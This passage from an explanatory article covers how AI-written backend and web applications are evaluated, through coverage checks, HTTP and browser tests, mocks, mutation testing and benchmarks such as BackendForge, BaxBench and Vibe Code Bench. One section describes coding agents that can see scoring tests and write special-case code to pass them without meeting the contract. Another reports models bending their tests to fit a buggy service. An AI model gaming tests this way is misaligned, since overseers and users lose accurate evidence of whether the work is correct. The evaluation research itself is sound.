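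A coverage script will miss most of these failures. For example, every path can be in place while two files use different date formats. Javalin, a Java framework, changed its notation for path parameters from `:id` to `{id}` in version 4. Models often used the old notation, which made Javalin stop with an error when it tried to register the path. A script that treats both notations as equivalent, as a good matcher should, would still count the endpoint as implemented.

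Other failures were simpler. DeepCode often left out a working start script. Cursor with GPT-4.1 kept generating messages that it was about to begin but never wrote a file, so it scored zero on every measure, including API coverage and the tests.

### Numbers that do not fit the definitions

Antigravity with Claude deployed 3 of its 22 Python projects, or 13.64%, but its pass@1 was 19.17%, the equivalent of about four projects. A project that doesn't start can't respond to a test request, so pass@1 should never be higher than the deployment rate.

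One possible explanation is that Peng and colleagues also require a health-check endpoint to respond, a condition that appears on the benchmark's website but not in the paper's definition. A working service without that endpoint would fail the deployment check but could still pass the tests. Antigravity with Gemini 3 Pro is an even clearer case, with no successful Python deployments but a pass@1 of 5.70%. If both figures are right, some services that the team counted as failed deployments were running.

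Some pass@1 figures are impossible under the published definition. The "hard" group has only one Java project, a login service with 52 tests. If a project counts only when every test passes, five attempts at one project can only give multiples of 20%. Yet MS-Agent with GPT-5.1 scores 0.98% there, and MetaGPT with GPT-5.1 scores 0.02%. The scores may be based on individual tests instead, but that doesn't explain the 0.02% either, because even one passing test in ten attempts would give 1/520, or 0.19%.

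The number of attempts is unclear too. The main text says all results are averages over five runs, while the appendix says the team generated ten samples per problem. Until the team explains how it calculated pass@1, it is safer to read the figures as a rough ranking than as the share of projects that passed every test. The large differences, such as the one between Copilot's 23.67% and MetaGPT's 2.85%, are probably real.

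The coverage figures don't quite match their formula either. The formula weights each project equally, so the results should rarely be simple fractions of the total number of endpoints. Yet every Python figure for the commercial tools is a multiple of 1/115, and every Java figure is a multiple of 1/116. This suggests that the team pooled 115 Python endpoints and 116 Java endpoints. Their list of projects has 153 Python endpoints and 178 Java endpoints, so the script may have missed some of the endpoints in the requirements. If the endpoints were pooled this way, MetaGPT had 84 of the 115 Python endpoints, only four more than Copilot.

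The abstract gives a maximum deployment rate of 100%, which is not in the main results table. It comes from the appendix, where Copilot with GPT-5 mini deployed all eight Java projects, with 67.24% coverage and a pass@1 of 4.57%. The version that Peng and colleagues published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, still has the 100% in its abstract. It also still gives 73.91% as the highest coverage, although MetaGPT reached 74.14% on Java.

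The abstract contrasts these maximums with the best pass@1, 23.67%, but each of the three figures comes from a different combination of tool and model. The same contrast appears within a single combination. Copilot with Claude deployed 21 of 22 Python projects and had most of the required endpoints, but its pass@1 was under 24%.

### What coverage is good for

Coverage is most useful as a list of missing endpoints. If a model leaves cancellation out of a booking service, the list shows DELETE /bookings/{id} before anyone has written a test or deployed the service. A developer can give that line to the model as its next instruction, but a score of 67% doesn't identify which endpoint to add.

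The list also helps explain failed tests. Suppose five tests of the booking service fail, and each one includes cancelling a booking. If the cancellation endpoint is missing, the five failures have one cause, and the other steps in those tests may be fine. If the endpoint is there, the developer can look for a fault in the cancellation code or in something it depends on. The same check can expose a renamed path, for example when `/bookings` is missing and an unexpected `/reservations` is present.

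Unexpected endpoints don't affect recall, but another reason to read them is that one could be a security problem, such as an endpoint that lists all users.

Test-suite coverage shows which parts of an API the tests missed. If a service passes every test but no test sends a DELETE request, the results don't show whether cancellation works. The tool from Corradini and colleagues lists the untested endpoints, as well as tested ones that aren't in the contract. In the pet shop example, the second list revealed that the tester had written PATCH instead of PUT in the tests.

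## Testing a running service through HTTP requests

Even with a complete list of endpoints, a tester has to send requests to the running service to find out what each endpoint does with the data it receives. One request is rarely enough, because many faults appear only when a later request reads data that an earlier one changed.

### How to build a service test

The tester starts the service in a known state, normally with an empty database, and creates the users and records that the test needs. The tester then sends the requests under test, checks the replies, and sends further requests to see whether the stored data changed correctly. Finally, the tester resets the service, because leftover data can spoil the next test. If one test leaves a booking for room 123A at 14:00, a correct service will reject a booking for the same slot in the next test. Kogler and colleagues therefore reset their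 services before every test.

Suppose the contract for the booking service also covers user accounts, a list of each user's own bookings, and confirmation emails. The tests below check persistence, access between users, a side effect, and invalid input. The evaluator supplies the functions that start, restart and remove the service.

```python
import os, uuid, pytest, requests
from harness import start_service, restart_service, remove_service

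API, MAIL = os.environ["API_URL"], os.environ["MAIL_URL"]
SLOT = {"room": "123A", "start": "2026-12-07T14:00:00Z",
        "end": "2026-12-07T15:00:00Z"}

@pytest.fixture(autouse=True)
def fresh_service():
    start_service()        # empty database, empty mailbox
    yield                  # the test runs here
    remove_service()

def new_user():
    email = f"{uuid.uuid4()}@example.com"
    reply = requests.post(f"{API}/users", json={
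        "email": email, "password": "a long test password"})
    return email, {"Authorization": f"Bearer {reply.json()['token']}"}

def book(user, **changes):
    return requests.post(f"{API}/bookings", json=SLOT | changes, headers=user)

def test_persistence():
    _, ana = new_user()
    url = f"{API}/bookings/{book(ana).json()['id']}"
    restart_service()      # same database
    assert requests.get(url, headers=ana).json()["room"] == "123A"

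def test_access():
    _, ana = new_user()
    _, ben = new_user()
    url = f"{API}/bookings/{book(ana).json()['id']}"
    assert requests.get(url, headers=ben).status_code == 404
    assert requests.delete(url, headers=ben).status_code == 404
    assert requests.get(url, headers=ana).status_code == 200

def test_side_effect():
    email, ana = new_user()
    book(ana)
    messages = requests.get(f"{MAIL}/messages").json()
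    assert [m["to"] for m in messages] == [email]

def test_invalid_input():
    _, ana = new_user()
    reply = book(ana, start=SLOT["end"], end=SLOT["start"])
    assert reply.status_code == 422
    assert requests.get(f"{API}/bookings", headers=ana).json() == []
```

The restart in the first test matters because a service that kept its bookings only in memory would answer every request correctly until someone restarted it.

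In the access test, Ben tries to read and delete Ana's booking. The test's last line catches a service that returns 404 to Ben but deletes the booking anyway, and one that returns 404 to everyone.

The invalid booking ends before it starts. A service could return the right error code and still store the booking, so the test also fetches Ana's list of bookings. Trying to book the same hour again would not reveal the error, because the `overlaps` function from the first section finds no clash between a 14:00–15:00 booking and one that runs from 15:00 back to 14:00.

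### Mock services for email and payment

`MAIL_URL` in these tests is the address of a mock email service. It accepts the same requests as a real email provider, but stores the messages for the test to read instead of sending them. A mock payment service works similarly. It might decline one particular card number so a tester can check that the order stays unpaid.

These mocks are safer than the ones inside unit tests, which can repeat the programmer's mistakes. The evaluator writes the mock from the documented format, and the generated service has to send it a real HTTP request. If the model names a field `recipient` instead of the documented `to`, the request fails.

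Five of the 56 tasks in the BackendForge benchmark (Guo et al., July 2026) include mock services for calendars, notifications or payments. The task description gives the mock's address and message format. A mock reproduces only the behavior its author thought of. For example, a real payment company may report the same payment twice, and a service that mishandles the duplicate will pass unless the mock also sends one.

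### 56 services and 7,890 tests

The BackendForge tasks come from real open-source programs, including the forum Discourse, the password manager Vaultwarden and the online-shop software Saleor. Guo and colleagues rewrote each program's endpoints, login method, rules and tests so that a model can't pass by reproducing memorized code. The model works as a coding agent and can test its own service. It must write a Python service and a Dockerfile, but can choose the framework and database.

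The evaluator then deploys the service and runs its tests. The 56 tasks have 7,890 tests in total, about 141 per service, and these send 24,798 requests. A test that runs with five different invalid dates counts as five tests. A service succeeds only if it passes all its tests.

Language models wrote most of this material. A test agent drafted tests from the English description and the OpenAPI contract, and a review agent removed those that the two documents did not support, which left 7,250. Only then did a code agent write a reference implementation, so the tests could not simply record what that program did. The same three agents then searched for gaps:

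1. The test agent proposes a new test and runs it on the reference implementation. If the reference passes, the agent discards the test.
2. If the reference fails, the review agent checks whether the description or the contract requires the expected result. If neither does, it rejects the test.
3. If the requirement is genuine, the reference has a bug, and the code agent repairs it. It may not change the documents or the test.
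4. The system reruns all the earlier tests for that service along with the new one. The new test enters the benchmark only if the repaired reference passes them all.

For the booking service, the test agent might propose that Ben shouldn't be able to delete Ana's booking. If the reference lets him delete it, the review agent looks for a supporting rule, such as "users manage only their own bookings". If it finds one, the code agent adds the missing owner check, and the system reruns the older tests to check that the repair didn't break anything else.

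This procedure added 640 tests, about 11 per service. The table shows the share of the 56 services that passed everything as the tests accumulated:

| Model | First 7,250 tests | After one round | After two rounds | All 7,890 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 42.9% | 37.5% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
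| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.1% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.4% | 10.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% |

The number of tests rose by 8.8%, but GPT-5.5 went from 31 successful services to 16 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 33 to 10. The all-pass rule explains some of this drop, since one new failure fails a whole service. The selection of tests also matters, because each new test had already exposed a bug in a service written by a model, and the test agent was instructed to write tests likely to catch typical mistakes of language models. Adding 640 randomly chosen valid tests would probably have lowered the scores much less.

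The final scores are fair if the contract requires what the tests check, but they don't estimate how many services would satisfy an ordinary user, who might never do any of the things tested. They aren't a lower limit either, because the number of passing services was still falling for both leading models when the procedure stopped. More rounds would probably have lowered the scores further.

The added tests also changed the ranking. Opus 4.7 led on the first set and GPT-5.5 on the full set. GPT-5.5's final lead is only six services, a little over one standard error if the two results are independent, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at this work. The final differences among the other models are one or two services.

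### Where the services failed

Guo and colleagues sorted the tests into six categories. The examples here are for the booking service:

| Category | Example | First tests | Added tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| API surface | GET /bookings/{id} replies in the documented format | 2,636 | 0 |
| Validation | The service refuses a booking that ends before it starts | 2,248 | 144 |
| Authorization | Ben can't delete Ana's booking | 1,041 | 191 |
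| Side effects | Closing a room cancels its bookings | 709 | 120 |
| Workflow | A manager can approve a request only once | 439 | 59 |
| State | A canceled booking also disappears from the list | 177 | 126 |

The procedure added no tests of the API surface. The first set of tests covered state least thoroughly, and the procedure increased the number of state tests by 71%. Checks of endpoints and formats miss faults involving state.

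Validation caused the most failures on the full set, from 23 for GPT-5.5 to 91 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro also had 79 authorization failures and 74 state failures. The rules they broke are mostly ordinary and were in the documents the model received. The difficulty seems to be applying all of them across about 42 endpoints.

### Tests for things the contract never said

A procedure that rewards tests for failing a program will also produce unfair tests, and the review agent is there to reject them. In the first section's example of deleting a missing booking, the agent should reject a test that accepts only 404 or only 204 unless the contract specifies which code to return. A tester who still wants to cover this case can accept both codes and then check that no other booking has disappeared.

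Less obvious versions are easy to write by accident. The persistence test above compares the room but not the start time, because a service might store `14:00:00Z` and return `14:00:00+00:00`, which is the same moment in different notation. The review agent's instructions also rule out guesses about the order of a list, the default number of results per page, and whether deleting one record deletes others. The review agent rejected 113 tests while Guo and colleagues were assembling the final set, most often because the test agent had assumed more than the documents specified.

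The weak point is the reviewer, which is also a language model. If it misreads the contract and approves a bad test, the code agent changes the reference to satisfy that test. The reference then passes, but this doesn't show that the test was fair. Having a person read the tests, starting with those that services from many different models all fail, would help.

### Adding attacks to the tests

A service can fulfill its contract and still let an unauthorized user read its files, so *BAXBENCH* (2025) follows its functional tests with attacks. The model must implement 28 scenarios in each of 14 web frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. The applications are small, with 1.9 endpoints on average.

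In one scenario, a file search, an attacker might request `../../secret.txt` to try to reach a file outside the permitted folder. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) describes a way to score such an attack automatically. The tester plants a random string in a file on the server and checks whether the attack can retrieve it. Some attacks need more than HTTP access. For instance, the tester has to open the database to find passwords stored as plain text.

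BaxBench reports the share of services that pass all the functional tests and the share that also resist every attack. It publishes results for three prompts. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gives the leaderboard's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as of 4 October 2026, from which the last column follows:

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of the correct services |
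|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder to write secure code | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Reminder naming the weaknesses tested | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

Without a security reminder in the prompt, about a third of the working services had a vulnerability the attacks could exploit. The model could avoid many of these vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned security. The last prompt is unrealistic because developers rarely know every relevant weakness in advance. BaxBench uses it only to estimate how much prompting could achieve.

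A successful attack proves that a service is vulnerable, but a failed one shows only that this attack didn't work. The security scores are therefore upper limits on how secure the services are. When von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new attacks for the same 28 scenarios, these succeeded against more than twice as many services as the experts' attacks had. A manual check of all 71 new attacks found only one that was unsound. The experts had looked for fewer weaknesses and tried fewer variants of attacks. The team excluded attacks that overload a service with data, because both the experts' versions and GPT-5's often failed services for lacking limits that the task never specified.

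The team also generated 40 new scenarios. On these, 83% of the services Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote were correct, but only 36% were both correct and secure. On the ten hardest scenarios, which had about five endpoints each, 25% were both correct and secure.

Comparing two sets of tests also revealed errors in the original benchmark. The functional tests agreed on 80.9% of services, and the worst disagreements exposed two faulty tests and two ambiguous task descriptions. In one scenario, the service turns images into an animation with a given time per frame. The BaxBench test treated the frame time as seconds, but the library it used reports milliseconds. As a result, almost every service failed, and the few that passed had set the time wrongly.

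Farinha found a different problem with the functional tests, which sometimes use values that a careful service would refuse. Farinha added a set of security requirements to each of the 28 scenarios and had Claude Opus 4.5 write the services in one framework. The number of correct services fell from 26 to 21, while the number both correct and secure rose from 17 to 18. Six services that had passed the functional tests without the requirements now failed them. Two had ordinary coding errors, but four were stricter than the task required. One of these rejected the test's password, `pass1`, because it was shorter than eight characters. Another would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies.

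Some of these failures are more unfair than others. One login test sent the user's name, which is not in the contract, along with the email and password, and the strict service rejected the request. OpenAPI allows extra fields by default, so the service was enforcing a restriction that the contract did not impose. Farinha later retested services written by a coding agent with longer passwords and keys and valid card numbers. With one framework, 20 services were correct and secure with the requirements and 17 without them. With another, the count was 19 in both cases. Farinha designed the requirements and chose the new test values after seeing the results, and each service is a single attempt, so this is modest evidence that the requirements help. It is stronger evidence that a few arbitrary test values can determine which prompt looks best.

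Strict services are also harder to test with attacks, because an attack ends without a result if the service refuses the login that the attack needs. In Farinha's first comparison, this left 10 services unassessed with the requirements and 5 without them.

### Adding the environment

BackendForge and BaxBench start from an empty folder, but *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing backend with part of its code removed. An agent based on GPT-5 went through 2,000 open-source repositories. For each suitable one, it wrote HTTP tests, built a Docker set-up, and deleted the code behind a group of endpoints. The model being tested has to write that code again. The benchmark has 224 such tasks in eight programming languages. In 92 of them, the Docker files are missing too, so the model also has to work out how to install and start the service.

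The model works in one container, and the evaluator builds and starts the finished service in another. Any library the model left out of its Dockerfile will be missing from the second container.

In January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 63.2% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 50.1% and GPT-5 49.4%, averaged over three attempts. On the 92 tasks with deleted Docker files, Sonnet 4.5 got about 78% of the services running, and about 80% of those passed the functional tests. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 got fewer than half running, but more than 80% of those passed. When their code ran, it was about as good as Sonnet 4.5's, though the services they started may have been the easier ones.

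The program that connects a model to the files and commands also made a large difference. GPT-5 solved about half the tasks with OpenHands but fewer than 20% with mini-SWE-agent. An ABC-Bench score therefore measures the combination of a model and the program that connects it, rather than the model alone.

Yang and colleagues kept a task only if its tests passed on the original service and failed after the feature was deleted. The first condition removes broken tests, and the second removes tests that pass even without the feature. Neither shows that a different but correct version would pass. The agent wrote the tests after reading the original code, so a test may depend on a detail of that code or on one of its bugs. The second condition is also easy to meet because almost any request to a missing feature fails, so a test that checks only for status code 200 could satisfy both.

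### What model-written tests miss

Models wrote most of the tests in BackendForge and ABC-Bench, so their habits as testers affect the scores. Shi, Luo and colleagues studied these habits in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (October 2026) with a method called BlindSpotEval, which covers unit tests for Java functions, not HTTP tests. Four models each wrote tests for 895 fairly complex functions using four prompting methods, which produced 14,320 test files. About 72% of the files were usable.

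For each function, the method lists the inputs a thorough tester would try. A function that takes a number should be tested with zero and a negative number, and one that takes text should be tested with empty text and null, Java's marker for a missing value. The usable tests included null in 34.8% of the cases where it applied, negative numbers in 23.8% and empty values in 38.8%. For true-or-false inputs, they covered over 93% of the values.

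The researchers also emptied the parts of each function that handle errors and checked whether any test then failed. A test failed about 10% of the time. In the other cases, the tests either never triggered the error or didn't check what happened next. The models mostly tested normal inputs that cause no errors, as human testers often do. The models missed the same things in a separate set of simple functions, though less often.

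In another 623 test files, 4.4% of the total, the expected results did not match what the existing code produced. Shi and colleagues treat the code as correct, so they count these tests as wrong, but a few may have found real bugs.

Service tests may not have these gaps to the same degree. Validation made up 31% of the first BackendForge tests, probably because a contract states limits that a tester of a Java function has to infer. The later search still found another 144 validation requirements that the reference implementation broke. Error handling may be the larger gap, because an HTTP test can reach it only if the tester can trigger a failure, such as making a mock payment service stop responding.

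### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is a direct way to find out what a test suite misses. The tester makes a small change that introduces a fault into the service, then runs the suite on the changed version, called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has caught the mutant. The mutation score is the number of mutants caught divided by the number created. The tests must first pass on the unchanged service, since a test that always fails would appear to catch every mutant.

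Consider four mutants of the booking service:

| Mutant | Caught by the four tests above? |
|---|---|
| The service keeps bookings in memory only | Yes, by the persistence test |
| DELETE no longer checks who owns the booking | Yes, by the access test |
| Confirmations go to the newest account, whoever made the booking | No, because the email test has only one user |
| The service accepts bookings that end at the moment they start | No, because the invalid booking runs backwards |

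The score is 2 out of 4. The survivors are more useful because they show that the email test needs a second user and that someone should test a booking that starts and ends at 14:00.

Mutation tools usually change code automatically, such as by replacing `<` with `<=`. Some of these changes have no visible effect, so no test could catch them, and others break something unrelated to the requirement under test. Kogler and colleagues instead wrote 228 mutants by hand for three open-source services, each breaking one of 106 requirements. In one mutant, the service returns a list of users that includes every email address but attaches each to the wrong person. A test that only checks whether the addresses are present would miss this bug, so the test must check that each address belongs to the right person.

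Ten models wrote one test per requirement. When the requirement set out every step and expected value, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tests caught 92% of the mutants and those of the small model Llama 3.1 8B caught 13%. When the requirement gave only the general aim, the best models' tests caught about half.

The models usually wrote better tests when they could try them on the running service and revise them, but the size of the improvement depended on whether the service was correct. With general requirements, GPT-5 Nano caught about 51% of the mutants without access to the service and 80% after working with a correct one. The published averages imply about 60% after working with a faulty one. With detailed requirements, four models did worse after working with a faulty service than with no service. Kogler and colleagues suggest that the models change their tests to match what the service does, including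 the bug.

That is a problem for coding agents that check their own work, because the service they are testing is usually the faulty one. Von Arx and colleagues told two agents to write their own tests for correctness and security on the BaxBench scenarios. Compared with writing the code in one go after a general reminder, GPT-5's share of services that were both correct and secure rose from 52% to 59%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 70% to 54%.

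### Why the agent should not see the scoring tests

An agent that can read the scoring tests can write a service that passes them without meeting the contract. If every test books room 123A, code that handles only that room gets a full score. An agent can end up writing such code without intending to cheat, by fixing one failing test after another. Guo and colleagues guarded against this even while building their reference implementation. Their code agent saw the names of failing tests and a short error summary, and its instructions forbade special cases for particular test names, email addresses or other test values.

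The models under evaluation see the description and the contract but none of the tests. This is fair only if the tests check only what those documents specify. Hiding the tests makes unstated requirements more harmful, because an agent that could read the test would learn that it had to return 404.

Guo and colleagues also tested an intermediate setup, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had a tool that ran the hidden tests and reported only whether the service passed or, if it didn't, whether it failed during the build, at start-up or in the tests. The number of successful services rose from 2 to 7 out of 56. With so little information, the agent could hardly have written code for particular tests, so most of the gain presumably came from knowing that it had not finished. In one task, however, it ran out of ideas after nine failures and submitted the service, although it could have kept trying.

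Keeping tests secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Von Arx and colleagues found the millisecond error because BaxBench is public. But publishing tests also risks contamination, so they propose continually producing new tasks. Each takes about two hours and less than $4 to generate, plus roughly 15 minutes for a person to check.

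## Testing an application through its user interface

HTTP tests bypass the pages people use, so finding faults in those pages requires a browser. For example, another element may cover a button, or a page may keep showing an old list after the server has stored a new booking.

### A chat program that nobody could enter

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with a working server and an unusable page. The benchmark has 20 programming tasks that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One task is to build a copy of Slack, the workplace chat program. The copy must run on three servers that share messages, keep working when the tester kills one of them, and accept connections from IRC, a much older chat system. The checks include 129 API tests, 11 IRC tests and 3 crash tests.

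One AI-written copy passed the backend and protocol checks. An AI agent then opened it in a browser and found that users could not get past the registration window. The API tests did not detect this problem because they send requests directly to the server.

The browser stage has a list of criteria, each describing something a user should be able to do or see, such as signing up, finding a channel or getting a clear message after a mistake. The agent tries each one and records evidence, and a separate judge assigns scores based on it. The final result is the lower of the backend and browser scores, so a perfect backend can't make up for a page that blocks every user. Averaging the two scores would give such a program at least half marks.

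Desai and colleagues use this stage only for things that are hard to check with fixed rules, such as layout and ease of use. They use ordinary tests for security, stored data and the order of messages. A browser agent would check those poorly because it can observe only what the page displays.

### Scripts that need an agreed interface

A scripted browser test is a program that finds elements on a page, such as text boxes and buttons, operates them and compares the result with an expected one. This script uses Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, to try the double booking from the first section on a fresh deployment:

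```python
from playwright.sync_api import expect

def book(page):
    page.get_by_test_id("room").fill("123A")
    page.get_by_test_id("start").fill("2026-12-07T14:00")
    page.get_by_test_id("end").fill("2026-12-07T15:00")
    page.get_by_test_id("submit").click()

def test_double_booking(page):
    page.goto("http://localhost:8000")
    book(page)
    expect(page.get_by_test_id("booking")).to_have_count(1)
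    book(page)
    expect(page.get_by_test_id("error")).to_be_visible()
    expect(page.get_by_test_id("booking")).to_have_count(1)
```

`get_by_test_id("room")` looks for an element with the hidden label `data-testid="room"` in the page's HTML. The script follows the same steps every time and needs no AI model, so an evaluator can repeat it with little compute. When the script fails, the developer can see which line failed.

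The script works only if the model knows the labels in advance. If the generated page calls its button `book-room` instead of `submit`, the script can't find it. Even with the right labels, the script fails if the page offers the rooms in a drop-down menu, because `fill` can only type text, although a person could easily pick the room. The software developer Willison wrote in March 2026 that many developers had avoided writing too many browser tests because a tiny change to a page's HTML could break a series of them.

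Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) built the *E2EDev* benchmark from scripts like this. They took 46 popular open-source web projects, including calculators and small games, and had GPT-4o assign fixed IDs to the important page elements. AI agents then read the source code and drafted requirements and tests, which people checked and corrected. The benchmark has 244 requirements and 703 tests. The requirements mention the IDs, so every model's version of a project should have the same ones.

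Each test has a starting condition, a user action and an expected outcome. In a test of the booking page, for example, room 123A is already booked at 14:00, a user tries to book it for the same hour, and an error should appear. A Python script carries out the steps.

A model meets a requirement only if its application passes every test for that requirement. The best result came from Claude Haiku 4.5 working through GPT-Engineer, a program in which one model builds the whole project. It met 53.75% of the requirements and passed 69.41% of the tests. With a plain prompt, the same model met 48.69% of the requirements. Haiku is Anthropic's cheaper line of models, so these results don't show what the strongest models of the time could do.

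Haiku 4.5 met only 5.39% of the requirements with the multi-agent system MetaGPT, partly because the agent acting as product manager kept rewriting or shortening them. If an ID disappeared in the rewriting, a script would fail even on a page that worked. The rewriting can't be the whole explanation, because 44% of MetaGPT's failures involved inconsistent code, such as missing files and syntax errors.

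The original projects pass all the tests, so none of the tests is impossible to pass. But as in ABC-Bench, agents wrote the tests from existing code, so some may depend on that code's details or bugs. The human review should have removed many such tests. Liu and colleagues also left out detailed checks of the backend, so the results mostly concern what happens on the page.

### Agents that follow written steps

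A browser agent can run the double-booking test from instructions in English: book room 123A for 14:00, try to book the same hour again, and check that the page refuses and lists only one booking. The test then proceeds like this:

1. A control program sends the model a screenshot of the page, often with a list of the elements on it.
2. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box.
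3. The control program carries out the action and sends a new screenshot.
4. They repeat this until the model has finished the steps or reached a limit.
5. The model compares what it saw with the expected outcome and gives a verdict.

The agent can test the page without being told whether it has a text box, a menu or a calendar. But it may click the wrong element, miss an error message, or accept the word "Booked" as proof of success without checking the list.

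*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to websites that models built from 101 short requests. One request was for a site where people can list their skills and search for others by skill, with a pale yellow background and brown buttons. GPT-4o drafted the tests, and two PhD students revised them, leaving 647. Each has an action and an expected result. For example, searching for a skill should bring up people who have it.

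The agent answers YES, PARTIAL or NO, and PARTIAL earns half a point. In 2025, the highest-scoring general-purpose model was DeepSeek-R1, at 27.8% with the website builder Bolt.diy. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on 600 examples of website building raised its score from 9.5% to 38.2%. These scores are old, but two patterns in them still help in interpreting browser-test results.

A single score for design and function makes a site look more useful than it is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.3% on tests of design, such as colors, but only 21.1% on tests of whether functions worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a wider gap, with scores of 52.0% and 17.1%.

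Second, start-up failures can hide the quality of the pages. o3-mini scored 19.6%, well below DeepSeek-R1, but 38.6% of its tests were on sites that didn't start. On the remaining tests it scored about 32%, compared with about 29% for DeepSeek-R1, though the sites that started may have been the easier ones.

Lu and colleagues also had people repeat the tests for three of the models. The agent's answers matched theirs in 86.1% to 94.4% of cases. High agreement was easier to reach because most of the answers were NO, and a judge that always answered NO would have matched the people in 58% to 70% of cases. The agent's overall scores were still within about 2.3 points of the human ones, partly because its mistakes went in both directions. People would have needed nearly 11 hours for each full set of tests, at an estimated cost of $378.

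Agents may also be better than simple scripts at getting through an unfamiliar application. In *Can an AI decision model stand in for your manual tester?*, Hamilton (2026) tried an AI player and a hand-coded bot on 21 Snake games that coding agents had built. The AI player did better and cost about 29 cents a game. Because Snake keeps score, the result is better evidence that an agent can operate a program than that it can judge one.

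### How much of the page to specify

An evaluator who writes browser tests has to decide how much freedom to give the models. Dementyev and Turner (2026), in *The Agents on Rails Files*, describe this problem in a benchmark for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications. The Rails Foundation commissioned the benchmark from their company, Evil Martians. In the first two stages, the instructions specified enough of the code for ordinary Rails tests to work. Some tasks in the third stage require a whole application but describe only what it should do, so two sessions with the same model can produce different pages that both meet the request.

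Dementyev and Turner therefore test these applications from outside, through a browser or through HTTP if there is an API contract. They argue that the tests must tolerate differences between valid designs. Their advice covers several strategies for an interface contract, an agreement about which parts of the page the tests may rely on. For the booking page, an evaluator could choose among these:

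| What the instructions specify | How the test finds the button | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden ID | A script looks up the ID | The script can press a button whose text is white on white |
| The visible label "Book" | A script looks for that text | A page that says "Reserve" fails |
| Only that users can book a room | A browser agent looks for a way to do it | The agent may misjudge the result |

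The first two are fair only if the instructions mention the ID or label, unlike the SWE-bench tests that required an unmentioned function name.

Dementyev and Turner also recommend UI mutation testing, which applies the planted faults from the previous section to pages. Suppose an evaluator changes the booking page so that it displays "Booked" without sending anything to the server. A test that reads only the message will still pass, so it needs another step, such as reloading the page and looking for the booking. The evaluator can also make harmless changes, such as moving the button to the other side of the page, and a test that fails after one of these is too strict.

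Planted faults may differ from the ones that developers really make. *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026) gets around this by taking a bug that developers have already fixed and putting it back. The evaluator then has a good version and a bad version of the same product, and runs the same tests on both:

| Good version | Bad version | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | The test detects the bug |
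| Fail | Pass | The test may treat the buggy behavior as correct |
| Fail | Fail | The test is broken, or it found a bug in both versions |
| Pass | Pass | The test missed the bug, unless it checks something unrelated |

A newly generated application may have no history of fixed bugs, so an evaluator could first check the browser agent on an established program with similar pages, then use it on the generated application.

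### One hundred web applications

*Vibe Code Bench* uses browser agents to test larger applications. It has 100 specifications: 24 for personal applications, such as a habit tracker, 45 for products that someone starting a business might build, and 31 for internal company tools. GPT-5 drafted the specifications and tests, and two product managers revised them, checking that the tests covered only what followed from the specifications.

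One example is Zeeter, a social network for short posts. In its tests, the browser agent has to sign up, edit a post, follow another user, and try to publish 281 letters when the limit is 280. The benchmark's 100 applications have 964 such tests, called workflows, with 10,131 steps in total. The published scores come from half of the applications, which have 473 workflows.

Each model has up to five hours to build each application, using a terminal, a browser, and Supabase, a service that provides a database and user accounts. It must also use React for the pages, because the applications were otherwise too varied to test at this scale. If the specification calls for email or payments, the model connects the application to a test mail server or to Stripe's test mode.

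Claude Sonnet 4.5 then controls a browser agent that tries each workflow in a new browser session. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass, under the benchmark's 90% rule, and a model's score is the average over 50 applications. If an application doesn't start, all its workflows fail. The March 2026 results were:

| Model | All applications | No email or payments | Email and payments | Cost per application |
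|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 61.8% | 71.3% | 29.6% | $11.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.6% | 63.6% | 41.6% | $8.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.5% | 60.6% | 23.8% | $17.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | 53.5% | 60.6% | 33.4% | $8.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5% | 59.4% | 24.7% | $5.91 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 37.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% | $4.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.0% | 38.4% | 3.6% | $3.83 |
| GLM-5 | 23.4% | 27.6% | 7.7% | $40.27 |
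| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.2% | 22.1% | 8.5% | $0.94 |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 17.5% | 20.4% | 7.9% | $0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus Thinking | 15.7% | 19.8% | 1.6% | $3.80 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 14.9% | 18.7% | 4.2% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.2% | 18.1% | 0.0% | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 Thinking | 11.4% | 14.3% | 5.8% | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 5.1% | 6.2% | 3.6% | $2.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% | $0.21 |

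The top two models are about 4 points apart, and each score has a standard error of more than 4 points, so their order is uncertain. The 16 models don't include any of the newer ones in the SWE-CoWork table, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Current models would probably score higher, but the March results can't show by how much.

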